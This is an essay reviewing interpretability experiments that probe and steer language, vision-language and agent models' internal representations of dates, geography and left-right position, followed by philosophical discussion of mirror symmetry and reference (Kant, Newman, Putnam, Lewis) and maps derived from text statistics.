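### A neuron for dates

Gurnee and Tegmark included a small steering experiment on time in their study of Llama-2. They looked for individual neurons with weights similar to the direction their probe had learned. The activity of one of these, neuron 3,610 in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B, correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of artworks.

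They gave the model the title and creator of a famous song, film or book, followed by "was written in 19", so that the next digit would give the decade. They held the time neuron at a fixed value throughout the prompt, repeated this for a range of values, and tracked the probabilities of the five most likely next tokens. For comparison, they did the same with nine other neurons from the same layer. They concluded that adjusting the time neuron alone can change the predicted token in all three cases.

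That conclusion establishes that the neuron affects the answer, but not that higher values make the predicted date later. Since the neuron's activity rises with the release date, higher values should move the most likely digit from 6 to 7 to 8, and lower values should move it the other way. A neuron that produced a 9 at both extremes would also "change the prediction", so a test of direction should check the order of the digits across the range of values, for many more than three works.

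Gurnee and Tegmark also held four neurons at zero, one at a time, and listed the Wikipedia passages where the model's loss rose most. Two were time neurons, including the one above, and two were space neurons. One passage described the "Carry On" films as running from "1958–19", where the correct next digit is 7. With the time neuron held at zero, the loss there rose by 0.912, so the probability of 7 fell to about 40% of its former value. The rise in loss doesn't show whether the lost probability went to earlier or later decades. In most of the ten passages for this neuron, the next token belonged to the title of an album, song or cartoon, or to a producer's name, rather than to a date. The neuron therefore seems to help with facts associated with a period as well as with the year itself.

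The ablation of one space neuron similarly doesn't show whether the neuron distinguishes north from south. All ten of its passages concern climate, and in seven of them the missing token is a code for a type of tropical climate. Tropical climates lie on both sides of the equator, so a neuron that tracked distance from the equator, with the same value at 15 degrees north and 15 degrees south, would help predict these codes just as well as one that tracked latitude.

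### From Tokyo to Buenos Aires

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, set out to show that a language model's internal geography affects its answers, using GPT-Neo and DeBERTa-v2, two models with fewer than two billion parameters. Distances among countries in activation space corresponded weakly to real distances, with an average Kendall's τ between 0.202 and 0.213 depending on how they measured distance in activation space. Probes could still decode the latitude and longitude of cities, and nonlinear probes did so more accurately than linear ones.

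They changed GPT-Neo's activation for a city's name in small steps, much as Li and colleagues had done with Othello boards. Steps in one direction reduced the error of the decoded coordinates, and steps in the other direction increased it. They then had GPT-Neo complete a sentence stating which country the city is in.

The share of correct countries rose by 0.0018 after 80 steps towards the true coordinates and fell by 0.4959, to nearly zero, after 80 steps away from them. The correct country's average logit (its score before conversion to a probability) rose by 0.0118 after the steps towards the true coordinates and fell by 9.25 after the steps away. Chen and colleagues suggest that the gains were small because the model was already close to its best.

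That may well be part of the reason, but the two edits probably also differed greatly in size. With a linear probe and squared error, each step towards the truth multiplies the decoding error by 1 − c, where c depends on the step size, and each step away multiplies it by 1 + c. If c is 0.05, then after 80 steps

0.95⁸⁰ ≈ 0.017 and 1.05⁸⁰ ≈ 50.

If the probe had placed a city 5 degrees too far east, the city would end up less than a tenth of a degree out in the first case and about 250 degrees out in the second. We wouldn't expect the model to name the right country in the second case. Other probes and measures of error would give different numbers, but the edits would match only if the researchers fixed the lengths of the edits.

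Moving away from the truth pushes each city further in whichever direction the probe was already wrong, which may be east for one city and south for another, so it also isn't the mirror image of moving towards the truth. The collapse in accuracy is evidence that the model uses the probe's directions, like the result of an ablation. Chen and colleagues found that random noise made no difference in a related experiment, so the model seems to be particularly sensitive to those directions.

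Their edit of Tokyo is more informative about direction. They trained a separate classifier to predict a city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer, then moved the activation for Tokyo towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose, and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell. More generally, scores rose for countries on the left of the world map and fell for those on the right. The shift was too small to change the predicted country.

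An edit towards the probe's west favoured western countries, so the effect had the correct sign. But the demonstration used selected cities and had no mirror-target control, and its output came from a classifier the researchers had trained rather than from text the model generated.

The result is also compatible with a network that has no map. In the hypothetical network described earlier, each country has a separate direction, and the probe weights each direction by its country's longitude. Moving an activation west by a small amount k changes its component along each country's direction by −k times that country's longitude. With k = 0.01, the component for Japan, at about 138 degrees east, falls by 1.38, and the component for Argentina, at about 64 degrees west, rises by 0.64. Every country in the western hemisphere gains and every country in the eastern hemisphere loses, as in the experiment.

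Stopping the edit halfway from Tokyo to Buenos Aires would distinguish the two explanations. In a linear probe's coordinates, the midpoint between the cities is in eastern Kenya. If the network has a continuous map, the edit should favour Kenya at the midpoint and Argentina only later. If the network has a separate direction for each country, the edit would favour Argentina and work against Kenya from the start.

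A mirror-target control would require a different pair of cities, such as Prague and Paris. On a linear probe's longitude scale, Buenos Aires is 198 degrees west of Tokyo, so the mirror target would be 198 degrees east of Tokyo, at 338 degrees. No place in the probe's training data has that longitude.

### Moving an object or choosing a word

If a model answers "left" after an edit, the edit may have changed the model's internal representation of the object's position, or it may only have made the word "left" more likely. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* reports high success rates but doesn't establish which of these happened.

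The experiment used Llama-3.2-3B. The researchers trained probes on sentences stating that one object is left of, right of, above, below, in front of or behind another, and used the probes' weights to build a direction for each relation. They then asked the model where the object was and added one of these directions to the last token's activation just before the model answered. They did 100 runs for each relation and counted a run as a success if the answer contained the intended word.

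| Steered relation | Successes out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Above | 100 |
| Below | 100 |
| Left | 100 |
| Right | 79 |
| In front | 62 |
| Behind | 5 |

Steering worked for both left and right, which is a signed effect, because a habit of always giving the same answer could not produce both words. However, the reported rates come without a comparison to random or unedited runs, so a general tendency to answer "left" may explain some of the difference between 100 and 79.

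The bigger problem is that every stage of the experiment involves the words "left" and "right". The probes were trained on sentences containing them, the edit came immediately before the model produced a word, and the score depended on which word it produced. A direction that only raised the probability of "left" would have scored 100 out of 100. The result shows that the edit changed the model's output, but not that it moved an object on an internal map.

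The paper predicts that opposite relations have opposite directions, so the vector for "right" should be minus the vector for "left", giving a cosine similarity of −1. The reported value at layer 24 is +0.964, an angle of about 15 degrees, which taken literally means that the two vectors point almost the same way. The most likely explanation is that the researchers reversed one vector of each pair before comparing them, but the paper doesn't state this. The steering results support that explanation, because adding two nearly identical vectors could hardly have produced "left" in one set of runs and "right" in the other.

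For "in front" and "behind", the similarity was 0.113 in the full activation space, where the two directions were nearly perpendicular, but 0.995 after projection onto the main components. The projection evidently discarded most of what distinguished "behind" from a reversal of "in front". That may be why steering towards "behind" failed 95 times out of 100. Steering towards "in front" worked far more often, which counts against the paper's suggestion that "in front of" is harder to steer because it consists of several tokens.

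Steering at different tokens helps to distinguish a direction that stands for position from one that stands for the words "left" and "right". *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) steers driving models from "left" to "right" at either the image tokens or the last token, while the prompt asks which blinker is lit. An effect at the image tokens would be better evidence about position than an effect at the last token, because the model still has to turn the edited information into an answer. An effect on a question whose answer isn't "left" or "right" would be even better evidence.

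### Moving objects in photographs

Kang and colleagues met both conditions. They began by running vision-language models on a photograph and on its mirror image, with the same question about whether one object was left or right of another. They copied part of the activations from the mirrored run into the original run and calculated

belief shift = (P_original − P_edited) / (P_original − P_mirrored),

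where P is the probability of the answer that is correct for the original photograph. A value of 0 means that the copying changed nothing, and 1 means that the model answered as if it had seen the mirrored photograph.

Copying the activations for the image had a strong effect in early layers and little effect later. Copying only the activations for the two objects' names worked in a narrow band of middle layers. In those layers, the word "dog" in the question apparently carries information about which side of the picture the dog is on. When Kang and colleagues copied activations from a recoloured photograph instead of a mirrored one, the results were mostly noise.

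To isolate the information about position, they placed computer-modelled objects in each cell of a four-by-four grid, on random backgrounds. For each object, they took the activation of its name with the object in each cell and subtracted the object's average over all cells. They then averaged the remainders over many objects to get a vector Δ(i, j) for column i and row j, which they call a spatial ID.

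They then tested these vectors on 100 real photographs. To move an object to column i, they changed the activation x of its name to

x + Δ(i, j) − Δ(3 − i, j),

with the columns numbered from 0 to 3. The vector they subtracted belongs to the mirror-image column. Moving an object to the far right therefore adds Δ(3, j) − Δ(0, j), and moving it to the far left adds exactly the opposite, so the design includes a mirror-target edit of equal size.

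The edit towards the right raised the probability of "right", and the edit towards the left raised that of "left", whichever answer was originally correct. In LLaVA, one of the models, horizontal edits did not affect answers about above and below, and vertical edits did not affect answers about left and right.

Answers to questions about distance are the best evidence that the edits changed an object's position and not just a word. An edit that moved one object to the right made the answer "far" more likely when the other object was on the left of the photograph, and "near" more likely when the other object was on the right. An edit that only made one word more likely couldn't do both. The model also became more likely to answer that an object was between two others as the edits moved it between them.

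Comparing different words in the question supports the same conclusion. Adding vectors taken from the objects' names to those names reversed 81% of the answers in a small Qwen model and 46% in a small LLaVA model. Doing the same with the words "left" and "right" in the question reversed only 19% and 30%, respectively.

Across eleven models with up to 14 billion parameters, the edits most likely to reverse the model's answer did so in a median of 64.6% of cases, compared with 29.5% for random vectors of the same length. The high rate for random vectors shows how disruptive the edits were. Kang and colleagues scaled each spatial ID to five times the length of the activation it was added to. They argue that subtracting the mirror-image vector limits the total length, but subtracting a vector that points roughly the opposite way makes the result longer. They also reported results from the three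 layers where steering worked best and measured the random vectors at the same layers, which somewhat favours the spatial IDs. These choices weaken the comparison of percentages more than they weaken the result on near and far, because disruption alone wouldn't produce the correct sign there.

Depth worked less well than left and right. In LLaVA, edits that moved an object upwards also made "front" more likely and "behind" less likely as answers, so the model doesn't seem to separate height from depth. The paper is inconsistent about which depth word goes with "above". The steering result pairs it with "front", but the discussion of where the words lie among the spatial IDs pairs it with "behind" at one point and "front" at another.

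The same procedure gave a signed result for time. Kang and colleagues calculated vectors for objects that appeared in different frames of short videos, then added them to the objects' names in questions about real videos. In LLaVA-Video, vectors from later frames made "after" more likely, and vectors from earlier frames made "before" more likely. The time-neuron experiment would need to show the same pattern with decades, although the order of events within a video is much simpler than the date of a song.

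### Exchanging two objects

Song and colleagues extended this work to scenes described in text. They used three vision-language models (LLaVA-1.6, InternVL3.5 and Pixtral) and the language model each was based on. The scenes contained two or three coloured shapes, and the question was whether one shape was, for example, left or right of another.

Suppose a model is asked whether the square is left or right of the triangle, and the square is on the right. Let v be the average activation for an object on the right minus the average for one on the left, with the effects of colour and shape removed. The edit subtracts v from the activation for "square" in the question and adds v to the activation for "triangle". This swaps the two positions, so the answer should change from "right" to "left".

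The design guards well against edits that only promote a word. If v only made the word "right" more likely, adding it to one name and subtracting it from the other would produce two changes that largely cancel out. The edit can work consistently only if the model compares the two objects and keeps track of which one the question is about.

The table gives the share of answers that changed as predicted, at the layer where the edit worked best.

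| Input | LLaVA-1.6 | InternVL3.5 | Pixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model, image | 75.0% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| Vision-language model, text | 53.6% | 87.0% | 82.3% |
| Underlying language model, text | 47.4% | 65.1% | 46.4% |

With only two possible answers, an edit that just destroyed the information would leave the model guessing and change about half of its answers. That could explain a rate of 46.4% but not 93.8%, so the controls matter for the language models. Song and colleagues tested random vectors of the same length, vectors with shuffled position labels and vectors perpendicular to the real ones, and all had much weaker effects. Simple disruption is therefore unlikely even where the rates are low, though the evidence is strongest for models that see an image.

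They also found a separate direction that distinguishes the object being located from the reference object in a question. These roles matter because "Is the square left of the triangle?" and "Is the triangle left of the square?" have opposite answers for the same scene. The researchers estimated the direction by comparing activations for the same shape in both roles. Reversing it reduced the preference for the correct answer more than random edits did. Strengthening it improved consistency on photographs, although they had estimated it from synthetic scenes. When Pixtral received the scenes as text, the share of pairs in which it answered both questions correctly rose from 57.8% to 65.7%.

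Steering an object's represented position to the left should make the model answer "left" when asked where that object is relative to another, and "right" when asked where the other object is relative to it. Researchers can't check this if they only ask about the object they edited.

### Agents that move

The difference between a place and a word is less of a problem when the output is a movement. Two studies have edited the plans of agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid.

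*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used probes to find how an agent's network represents the direction it plans to move at each square. In one example, the agent normally took the shorter of two routes. The researchers added the representation of "down" at a square where the longer route began, and of "never" at squares along the short route. The agent then formed and followed a plan to take the longer route. In another example, they used "right" in the same way to change a box's route.

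These edits changed the agent's behaviour as intended, but they combined adding "down" with making the network represent the short route as one the agent will never take. The second change alone may be enough to make the agent choose the longer route. Testing whether a direction stands for left rather than right would require a level with two equally long detours that are mirror images of each other. Adding "left" or "right" at the fork should then send the agent along opposite detours.

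*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) comes closer to that design. It describes a recurrent network with separate groups of units, called channels, for movement in each direction. Activity in the channels for one direction suppresses the final action channels for the others. To check this account, the researchers edited the channels to make the agent take a randomly chosen action at any step of a level. The choice covers every direction, so the test includes each direction and its opposite. Scoring each direction separately would reveal any mix-up of left and right, which an average over all actions could partly hide.

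Experiments on robots that follow spoken or written instructions show why decoding alone can't replace such tests. In *STAGE*, Jin, Liang and Shen (2026) kept the camera image and the robot's state fixed and changed only the object named in the instruction. Linear probes could decode the requested object from the activations of OpenVLA, a network that controls a robot arm. But the arm's movements responded to the change in only 6.8% of cases, using a threshold for a response based on how much rewording the instruction changed the movements. With Octo, another such network, they responded in 42.7%. Preliminary attempts to change OpenVLA's actions by copying activations between runs had little effect.

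The main measure of response doesn't record the direction of a change in movement. It is the length of the difference between the old and new movements, after each component is scaled by its usual variation. A gripper that swings 5 centimetres to the left of its original course therefore gets the same score as one that swings 5 centimetres to the right. Another measure compares how closely the movement points towards the requested object and towards a competing one, so it can detect a turn in the wrong direction. In 600 trials where the instruction described the object by its position relative to another, a separate vision-language model usually identified the correct object. In 44.0% of all trials, it did so while the arm's movement pointed towards the wrong object or not clearly towards either.

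## Would the tests still pass if everything were mirrored together?

Steering shows which way a robot turns after a researcher edits its activations, but the researcher must already know which turns are left turns. If someone mirrored the activations, the robot's camera and motors, and the maze it drives through, every test described so far would still pass. Philosophers have long argued about similar cases, and some of their arguments seem to cast doubt on far more than the distinction between left and right.

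### Reflecting only the activations

Reflecting a network's activations changes nothing in its behaviour if the next layer's weights undo the reflection. Let h be an activation, written as a column of numbers, W the next layer's weights, and Q an orthogonal matrix such as a reflection. Replacing h with Qh, W with WQ⁻¹ and the steering direction v with Qv gives

WQ⁻¹(Qh + αQv) = W(h + αv),

so every steering result stays the same too.

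For example, let the activation be h = (3, 2), and let the weights (1, 4) turn it into a preference for "right" of 3 + 8 = 11. Adding v = (0, 1) raises the preference to 15. Reversing the sign of the second coordinate makes the activation (3, −2) and the weights (1, −4). The preference is still 11, but it now takes (0, −1) to raise it to 15, and adding the original v lowers it to 7. The same vector therefore steers the two networks in opposite directions, although they give identical outputs for every input.

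This works for entire language models. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proved it for transformers, the design behind most such models, to shrink them. Each transformer block reads from a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and adds its output back. Multiplying all the weights that write to the stream by Q, and all the weights that read from it by the inverse of Q, reflects the stream. The only other operation on the stream is RMSNorm, which rescales each activation to a standard length. Q doesn't change lengths, so reflecting before or after the rescaling gives the same result. *ProcrustesGPT* (2025) notes that Q need not be a proper rotation.

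Some transformers use LayerNorm instead, which also subtracts the average of an activation's numbers. Karasan (2026) notes in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* that Q must then leave the direction (1, 1, …, 1) unchanged. Many reflections still do this, including any that swaps two coordinates. Ashkboos and colleagues also show how to convert LayerNorm to RMSNorm by moving the subtraction into the neighbouring weights.

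The argument holds exactly for states that the network writes and reads only through linear maps. It fails for most reflections inside a feed-forward block, where each neuron applies its own nonlinear function. The common function ReLU leaves 3 unchanged but turns −3 into 0, so a ReLU neuron's sign can't simply be reversed. Reordering the neurons still doesn't change the block's output, and *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) uses this in its proof. Llama-2's feed-forward blocks multiply each neuron's nonlinear output by a second, linear term. Reversing the sign of that term and of the neuron's output weights reverses the neuron's activity and changes nothing else. The sign of Gurnee and Tegmark's time neuron is therefore arbitrary too.

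Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, applied such a transformation to a 200-million-parameter model. They multiplied all the weights that read from or write to the residual stream by a random orthogonal matrix or its inverse. The model's prediction error, about 3.02 nats, changed much less than it varies between training runs with different random seeds.

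They also found that some coordinates stand out in trained models. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates took extreme values, which shouldn't happen if all directions were equivalent during training. They tentatively attributed this to Adam, a popular training algorithm that scales the update to each weight separately. This still doesn't give the stream a natural "right". Reversing a weight's sign reverses its updates without changing their size, so Adam can make a coordinate stand out without favouring either end of it.

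Separately trained networks may differ by roughly such a transformation. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine small Pythia models that started from different random weights. The orthogonal matrix that best mapped one model's activations onto another's was about as far from the identity as a random one. Three steering directions taken from one model and added unchanged to others disturbed the output 1.8 to 10 times as much as in the original. In a much smaller network whose copies shared the same output weights, a direction tied to those weights did transfer. But the preprint also reports that features learned separately from each Pythia model's activations matched with an average cosine similarity above 0.9, which is hard to reconcile with a random rotation in 512 dimensions.

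A steering result therefore relates a direction to a network's inputs and outputs. Adding a vector v can make a particular robot turn right, but the numbers in v don't specify left or right on their own.

### A mirrored agent in a mirrored maze

The next step is to mirror the inputs and outputs as well. Let g be the operation that exchanges left and right, let s be what the agent observes, and let a be its action. If the original agent takes action a in situation s with probability π(a | s), the mirrored agent takes the mirrored action in the mirrored situation with the same probability:

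π′(ga | gs) = π(a | s).

In the mirrored maze, each mirrored action has the mirrored result with the same probability as in the original maze, and earns the same reward. The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so every run in the original maze has a mirror image that is equally likely and equally successful.

The mirrored agent differs from the original only in its first and last weights. Its first weights undo the reflection of the camera image, so all the activations between the first and last weights are identical to the original agent's. Its last weights reflect the action, so a direction v that makes the original agent turn right makes the mirrored agent turn left.

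A probe trained on the mirrored agent's actual positions would find −v as the agent's direction for "right", and adding −v would make the agent turn right, so the test would pass and its conclusion would be true. The table also includes a mirrored researcher, who uses "right" for what we call left, and a robot whose left and right motor wires were swapped after training.

| Agent and maze | Researcher's words | Direction the probe labels "right" | Turn after adding it, in our words | Result |
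|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ours | v | Right | Pass |
| Mirrored | Ours | −v | Right | Pass |
| Mirrored | Mirrored | v | Left | Pass |
| Original, motor wires swapped | Ours | v | Left | Fail |

Only the last row fails, because the actions are mirrored but not the inputs. *Expert-Guided Symmetry Detection in Markov Decision Processes* (2021) shows the same thing with CartPole, a simulated task in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole. Reversing the starting state, the action and the resulting state together is consistent with the simulation's physics. Leaving the resulting state unreversed reduced the paper's measure of agreement to 0.00, and reversing only the actions also failed.

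CartPole looks the same in a mirror, so a mirrored agent can do equally well in the original environment. *Reflex* (Zhen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that every such environment has an optimal strategy that responds to mirrored situations with mirrored actions. A maze with an irregular layout has no such symmetry, so the maze has to be mirrored along with the agent.

Mirroring a real robot completely is harder. In *MirrorDuo*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) flipped the camera images, arm positions and movements in recorded demonstrations to teach simulated robot arms the mirrored version of a task. In the flipped images, a wrist that sticks out to the right of the arm appears on its left, which never happens on the real robot. On a task called Square, their best-performing method succeeded 95% of the time in the original arrangement and 93% in the mirrored one. On another task,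 Coffee, the same method's success rates were 62% and 33%. Visual asymmetries like the wrist may explain part of that gap, although the researchers didn't isolate their effect on this task.

### Explaining "left" by radio

Immanuel Kant raised a version of this problem in 1768. A left hand and its mirror image have the same angles and the same distances between their parts, yet the left hand can't fill the space that a right hand occupies. Kant called such pairs incongruent counterparts. He argued that if the first thing created had been a single hand, it would already have been either left or right. Since the relations among its parts couldn't determine which, he concluded that space itself must do so. The opposing view is that a lone hand is neither left nor right until there is something to compare it with. The two agents' activations support this second view, because identical numbers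 accompany right turns in one agent and left turns in the other.

In 1964, the science writer Martin Gardner turned the puzzle into a problem of communication by asking how we could explain "left" to distant beings by message alone, if there is no object we can both see. He named this the Ozma problem, after an early search for radio signals from other planets. A picture sent row by row doesn't help unless the recipients know at which end each row starts. Telling them which way most biological molecules twist doesn't help either, since life elsewhere may have started with the opposite twist.

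Until 1956, physicists generally assumed that the laws of nature don't distinguish left from right, a principle called parity conservation. Chien-Shiung Wu then tested it with cobalt-60, a radioactive metal that decays through the weak force. When the spins of the nuclei were lined up, more electrons came out on one side than the other. Seen from the side with more electrons, the nuclei spin clockwise. We could tell the distant beings to repeat the experiment and call that direction clockwise. The top of a wheel turning clockwise moves to the right, so this also defines "right". Beings made of antimatter would get the answer backwards, but the decays of particles called kaons could reveal that they were made of antimatter.

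An exact mirror image of a laboratory is therefore physically impossible, at least without replacing its matter with antimatter, because the cobalt in it would emit electrons to the wrong side. This makes no practical difference to the mirrored agent, since neither its network nor the maze depends on radioactive decay. The experiment also still requires something shared, though it is a process instead of an object, and the recipients still have to work out what we mean by "cobalt" and "electron".

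### Newman's objection

Perhaps those words have the same problem as "left". In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that we know only the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern of relations among its parts. Max Newman replied in 1928 with a theorem, which *Is Structure Not Enough?* (2003) sets out. If a collection of things has the right number of members, there are relations among them with any structure you like.

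For example, we can pair five pebbles with the five Swiss cities from the train table and call two pebbles "33 apart" if their cities are 33 minutes apart by train. The pebbles then have the same structure as the train table. We could do this with any five things, so if we know only that some relation among five things has this structure, we know only that there are five of them.

This objection usually doesn't apply to claims about internal maps, because they specify the relation, such as straight-line distance between activations. The ruler distances between five pebbles scattered on a desk almost certainly won't match the train table. The objection does apply when researchers can choose the relation after seeing the data, as they do when they fit an unpenalised probe with more weights than landmarks. Testing predictions for places left out of the fitting solves this problem, because a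 relation invented for five pebbles gives no prediction for a sixth.

Philosophers disagree about how seriously the objection undermines Russell's view. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* distinguishes two readings. If we know only that some suitable relations exist, our knowledge reduces to a claim about how many objects there are, but if we know the pattern of the actual relations, we know a great deal, even without knowing which objects stand in them. *Is Structure Not Enough?* goes further and argues that the charge of triviality doesn't show that structural knowledge is uninformative.

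A modern version of Newman's objection covers theories that also make observable predictions. A theory's Ramsey sentence replaces every term for something unobservable with "there is some relation such that …". According to *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013), this sentence is true if the theory gets the observations right and the number of unobservable things is suitable. In a steering experiment, the inputs and movements serve as the observations, and they constrain any account of what happens between them.

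Even the second reading can't distinguish a map from its mirror image. Suppose we add the handedness of every triangle of landmarks to the structure. Reflecting the map turns every anticlockwise triangle clockwise and every clockwise triangle anticlockwise. Unless we specify which kind of triangle is anticlockwise, the original and its reflection have the same pattern, with the two kinds exchanged.

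### Putnam's permutation argument

Hilary Putnam extended the worry from relations to all words in several works, including ones from 1978, 1980 and 1981. He was arguing against metaphysical realism, which *Models, Reference and Reality* divides into two doctrines: there is one fixed world independent of language, and the world itself determines a unique relation of reference between words and things.

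1. An interpretation of a language assigns a thing to each name and a set of things, or of pairs of things, to each descriptive term. These assignments determine which sentences are true.
2. Choose any way of shuffling the things in the world. Reassign each name to the thing that replaces its old referent, and shuffle the sets and pairs in the same way.
3. Every sentence that was true before is still true, and every false one is still false.
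4. The truth of all our sentences therefore can't determine what our words refer to.
5. Anything we add to settle the matter, such as a theory that words refer to what causes their use, consists of more sentences, and step 3 applies to those as well.

Suppose the shuffle exchanges Lisbon and Berlin. "Lisbon" now refers to Berlin, and "west of" now refers to a different relation, west*. One city is west* of another if the first city's replacement is west of the second's. "Lisbon is west of Berlin" now means that Berlin is west* of Lisbon, which is true because Lisbon really is west of Berlin. *The model theoretic argument* gives an example in which "cat" might apply to cherries.

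Putnam's argument works with any shuffle of the domain, because it reinterprets the relations along with the names. The earlier sections held relations such as distance fixed, so only symmetries of the domain could leave everything unchanged. Reinterpreting every location as its mirror image, and every direction term to match, is a special case of his argument.

Putnam thought the conclusion that "cat" might refer to cherries was absurd, and he blamed metaphysical realism for it. According to *External Reference and Residual Magic*, his own account of reference relies on causal chains and direct access to the world.

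### Is an anchor just more theory?

Premise 5 is the weakest, and it matters most here, because an anchor ties a map to the world through inputs, labels and actions. Putnam replied to such proposals that a causal theory of reference is "just more theory", since a shuffled interpretation also assigns the word "cause" a different relation, cause*.

David Lewis gives the best-known reply in *Putnam's Paradox*. He accepts that the argument refutes global descriptivism, the view that all our words get their reference together from the theory that contains them. But he argues that a constraint on reference is a condition an interpretation has to meet, and that reinterpreting a sentence that states the constraint doesn't make the new interpretation meet it. For example, if words refer to their causes, "Lisbon" refers to Lisbon whether or not anyone has a theory of causation.

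Lewis preferred a constraint based on naturalness rather than causation. He held that some properties are more natural than others, and that interpretations should favour the natural ones. This rules out west*, which depends on an arbitrary swap of two cities, but not a mirror image, because turning left is as natural as turning right. Ruling out the mirror image seems to require an actual cause or action.

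Putnam's defenders answer that he never expected a sentence to fix reference by itself. They read him as challenging realists to explain how causation could pick out a single reference relation, and as arguing that no explanation was both substantial and plausible. Reynolds, in *The model theoretic argument, indirect realism, and the causal theory of reference*, applies the challenge to theories of perception. If we perceive only inner stand-ins for things, it is hard to explain how causation connects our words to the things themselves. Reynolds concludes that anyone who holds a causal theory of reference should accept that we perceive things directly.

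Suppose a parcel lies behind the left-hand door at a junction, and a researcher's edit sends a robot to the right-hand door. A shuffled interpretation could make the sentence "The robot reached the parcel" true, but the robot would still return without the parcel, because changing the meaning of "left" doesn't change the current in its motors. Lewis is therefore right that anchors have their effects whether or not anyone describes them.

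Putnam could still ask what fixes the reference of "door" and "parcel" when the researcher reports the result. The same question arises when someone reads a temperature from a thermometer, so it gives no reason to trust an anchored map less than any other measurement. It may well still be a serious problem for a general theory of reference.

### Learning "left" by pointing

A child learns which side is left from someone who points to it or touches the child's left hand. The child couldn't learn this from a definition that mentions only distances or other relations that a mirror preserves. The tests in this field rely on researchers who have already learned left from right this way. The mirrored researcher in the table learned the words from mirrored teachers, so "v means right" is true in that researcher's language, and it would be unreasonable to call the test defective for supporting that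 claim.

Text can be mirrored too. Suppose a company swapped "left" and "right" in every document before training a language model. The model could predict the altered text as well as an ordinary model predicts ordinary text, and steering experiments would succeed if they were scored with the swapped words. But if someone asked the model which hand most people write with, it would answer "the left". The person asking would notice the mistake because they learned the words from people who could show them which hand was which.

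Partial mirroring is the practical danger, especially when it affects both the labels and the scoring. Software for training vision models often flips images horizontally to create extra examples. If a laboratory accidentally flipped all of its video, then used that video both to label the robot's surroundings and to record its turns, a steering test would pass with left and right exchanged. The test failed when the motor wires were swapped because the researcher saw the real turns. Here the labels and the recorded turns are both flipped, so the errors cancel out, but anyone standing next to the robot would see which way it turned.

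## Does an anchored map refer to places or to text about places?

The tests so far can show that a language model's internal map has east on the correct side, but not whether it is a map of cities or of what people write about them. Suppose a probe decodes the longitude of cities outside its training data, landmarks rule out the mirror image, and an edit that moves Prague west makes the model favour France over Ukraine. All of the model's information about Prague still came from text. Writers tend to mention neighbouring cities together and use similar words about them, so the statistics of place names follow much the same arrangement as the places.

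### Maps from word counts

A map can be extracted from text without a neural network. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, took 50 large US cities and articles from three newspapers of the mid-1990s. They counted how often each word appeared in each paragraph, which for the *New York Times* gave a table of 53,263 words by 35,299 paragraphs. They then used latent semantic analysis to compress each word's row to 300 numbers. Two cities get similar numbers if similar words surround them, even if they never share a paragraph. From the similarities between cities, they made a flat map and correlated its two axes with real longitude and latitude.

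| Source of the map | Correlation with longitude | Correlation with latitude |
|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| *New York Times* | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| *Los Angeles Times* | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Web text | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| 28 students' estimates, averaged | 0.81 | 0.83 |

The researchers used web text to check the newspaper results. News stories often open with a city and its state, so Memphis and Nashville might look alike only because "Tennessee" follows both. This time the researchers counted only how often city names occurred within a few words of each other in a trillion words of web text, and the correlations were similar. All the correlations from text are modest, but the procedure uses no geographical data until the final comparison.

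Louwerse and Zwaan acknowledge that their method can't distinguish the real layout from one with north and south, or east and west, reversed. But text can supply the orientation too. Gatti, Marelli and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations*, used word embeddings to define the linguistic latitude of a city k as

cos(k, North) − cos(k, South),

where cos is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of two words. Linguistic longitude uses "East" and "West" in the same way. Across 25 European capitals and eight languages, capitals further north had higher linguistic latitudes and capitals further east had higher linguistic longitudes. The fit was loose, with real latitude explaining about 24% of the variation and real longitude about 10%.

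This method uses the words "North" and "East" as landmarks, and they come from the same text as the city names. Swapping "East" and "West" throughout the text would change the sign of every linguistic longitude, although no city had moved. A map can therefore have a definite orientation that depends entirely on words.

Text statistics can predict the locations of places that don't exist. In *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language* (2012), Louwerse and Benesh analysed Tolkien's *The Hobbit* and *The Lord of the Rings*. How often the names of cities occurred together predicted the cities' longitude and latitude in Middle-earth.

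Landmarks and steering could in principle also work for a fictional place such as Middle-earth. A researcher could use three cities to rule out the mirror image, then check that an eastward edit made a language model more likely to answer Mordor and that a westward edit made it more likely to answer the Shire. Passing would show that the model's map agrees with Tolkien's, including on which side is east.

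A map learned from text may still refer to real cities. Most people who know roughly where Ulaanbaatar is have never been there and learned it from books, maps or other people. Louwerse and Benesh also compared people who had read Tolkien's texts with people who had memorised a map of Middle-earth. The two groups gave very similar estimates of where the cities lay, but the text statistics predicted the readers' estimates better than the map learners'. How people learned the locations can therefore show in their estimates even when the overall layout looks the same.

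### More than the spelling of a name

A language model's internal states differ between places that share a name. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) examined activations for names in context, such as "Georgia" in sentences about the country and about the US state. In Llama-2-7B, the activations for the two Georgias were mixed before the first layer and clearly separate by layer 8. Over many ambiguous names, a score for how well the activations grouped by the thing named rose from 0.38 to 0.87, where 1 is perfect.

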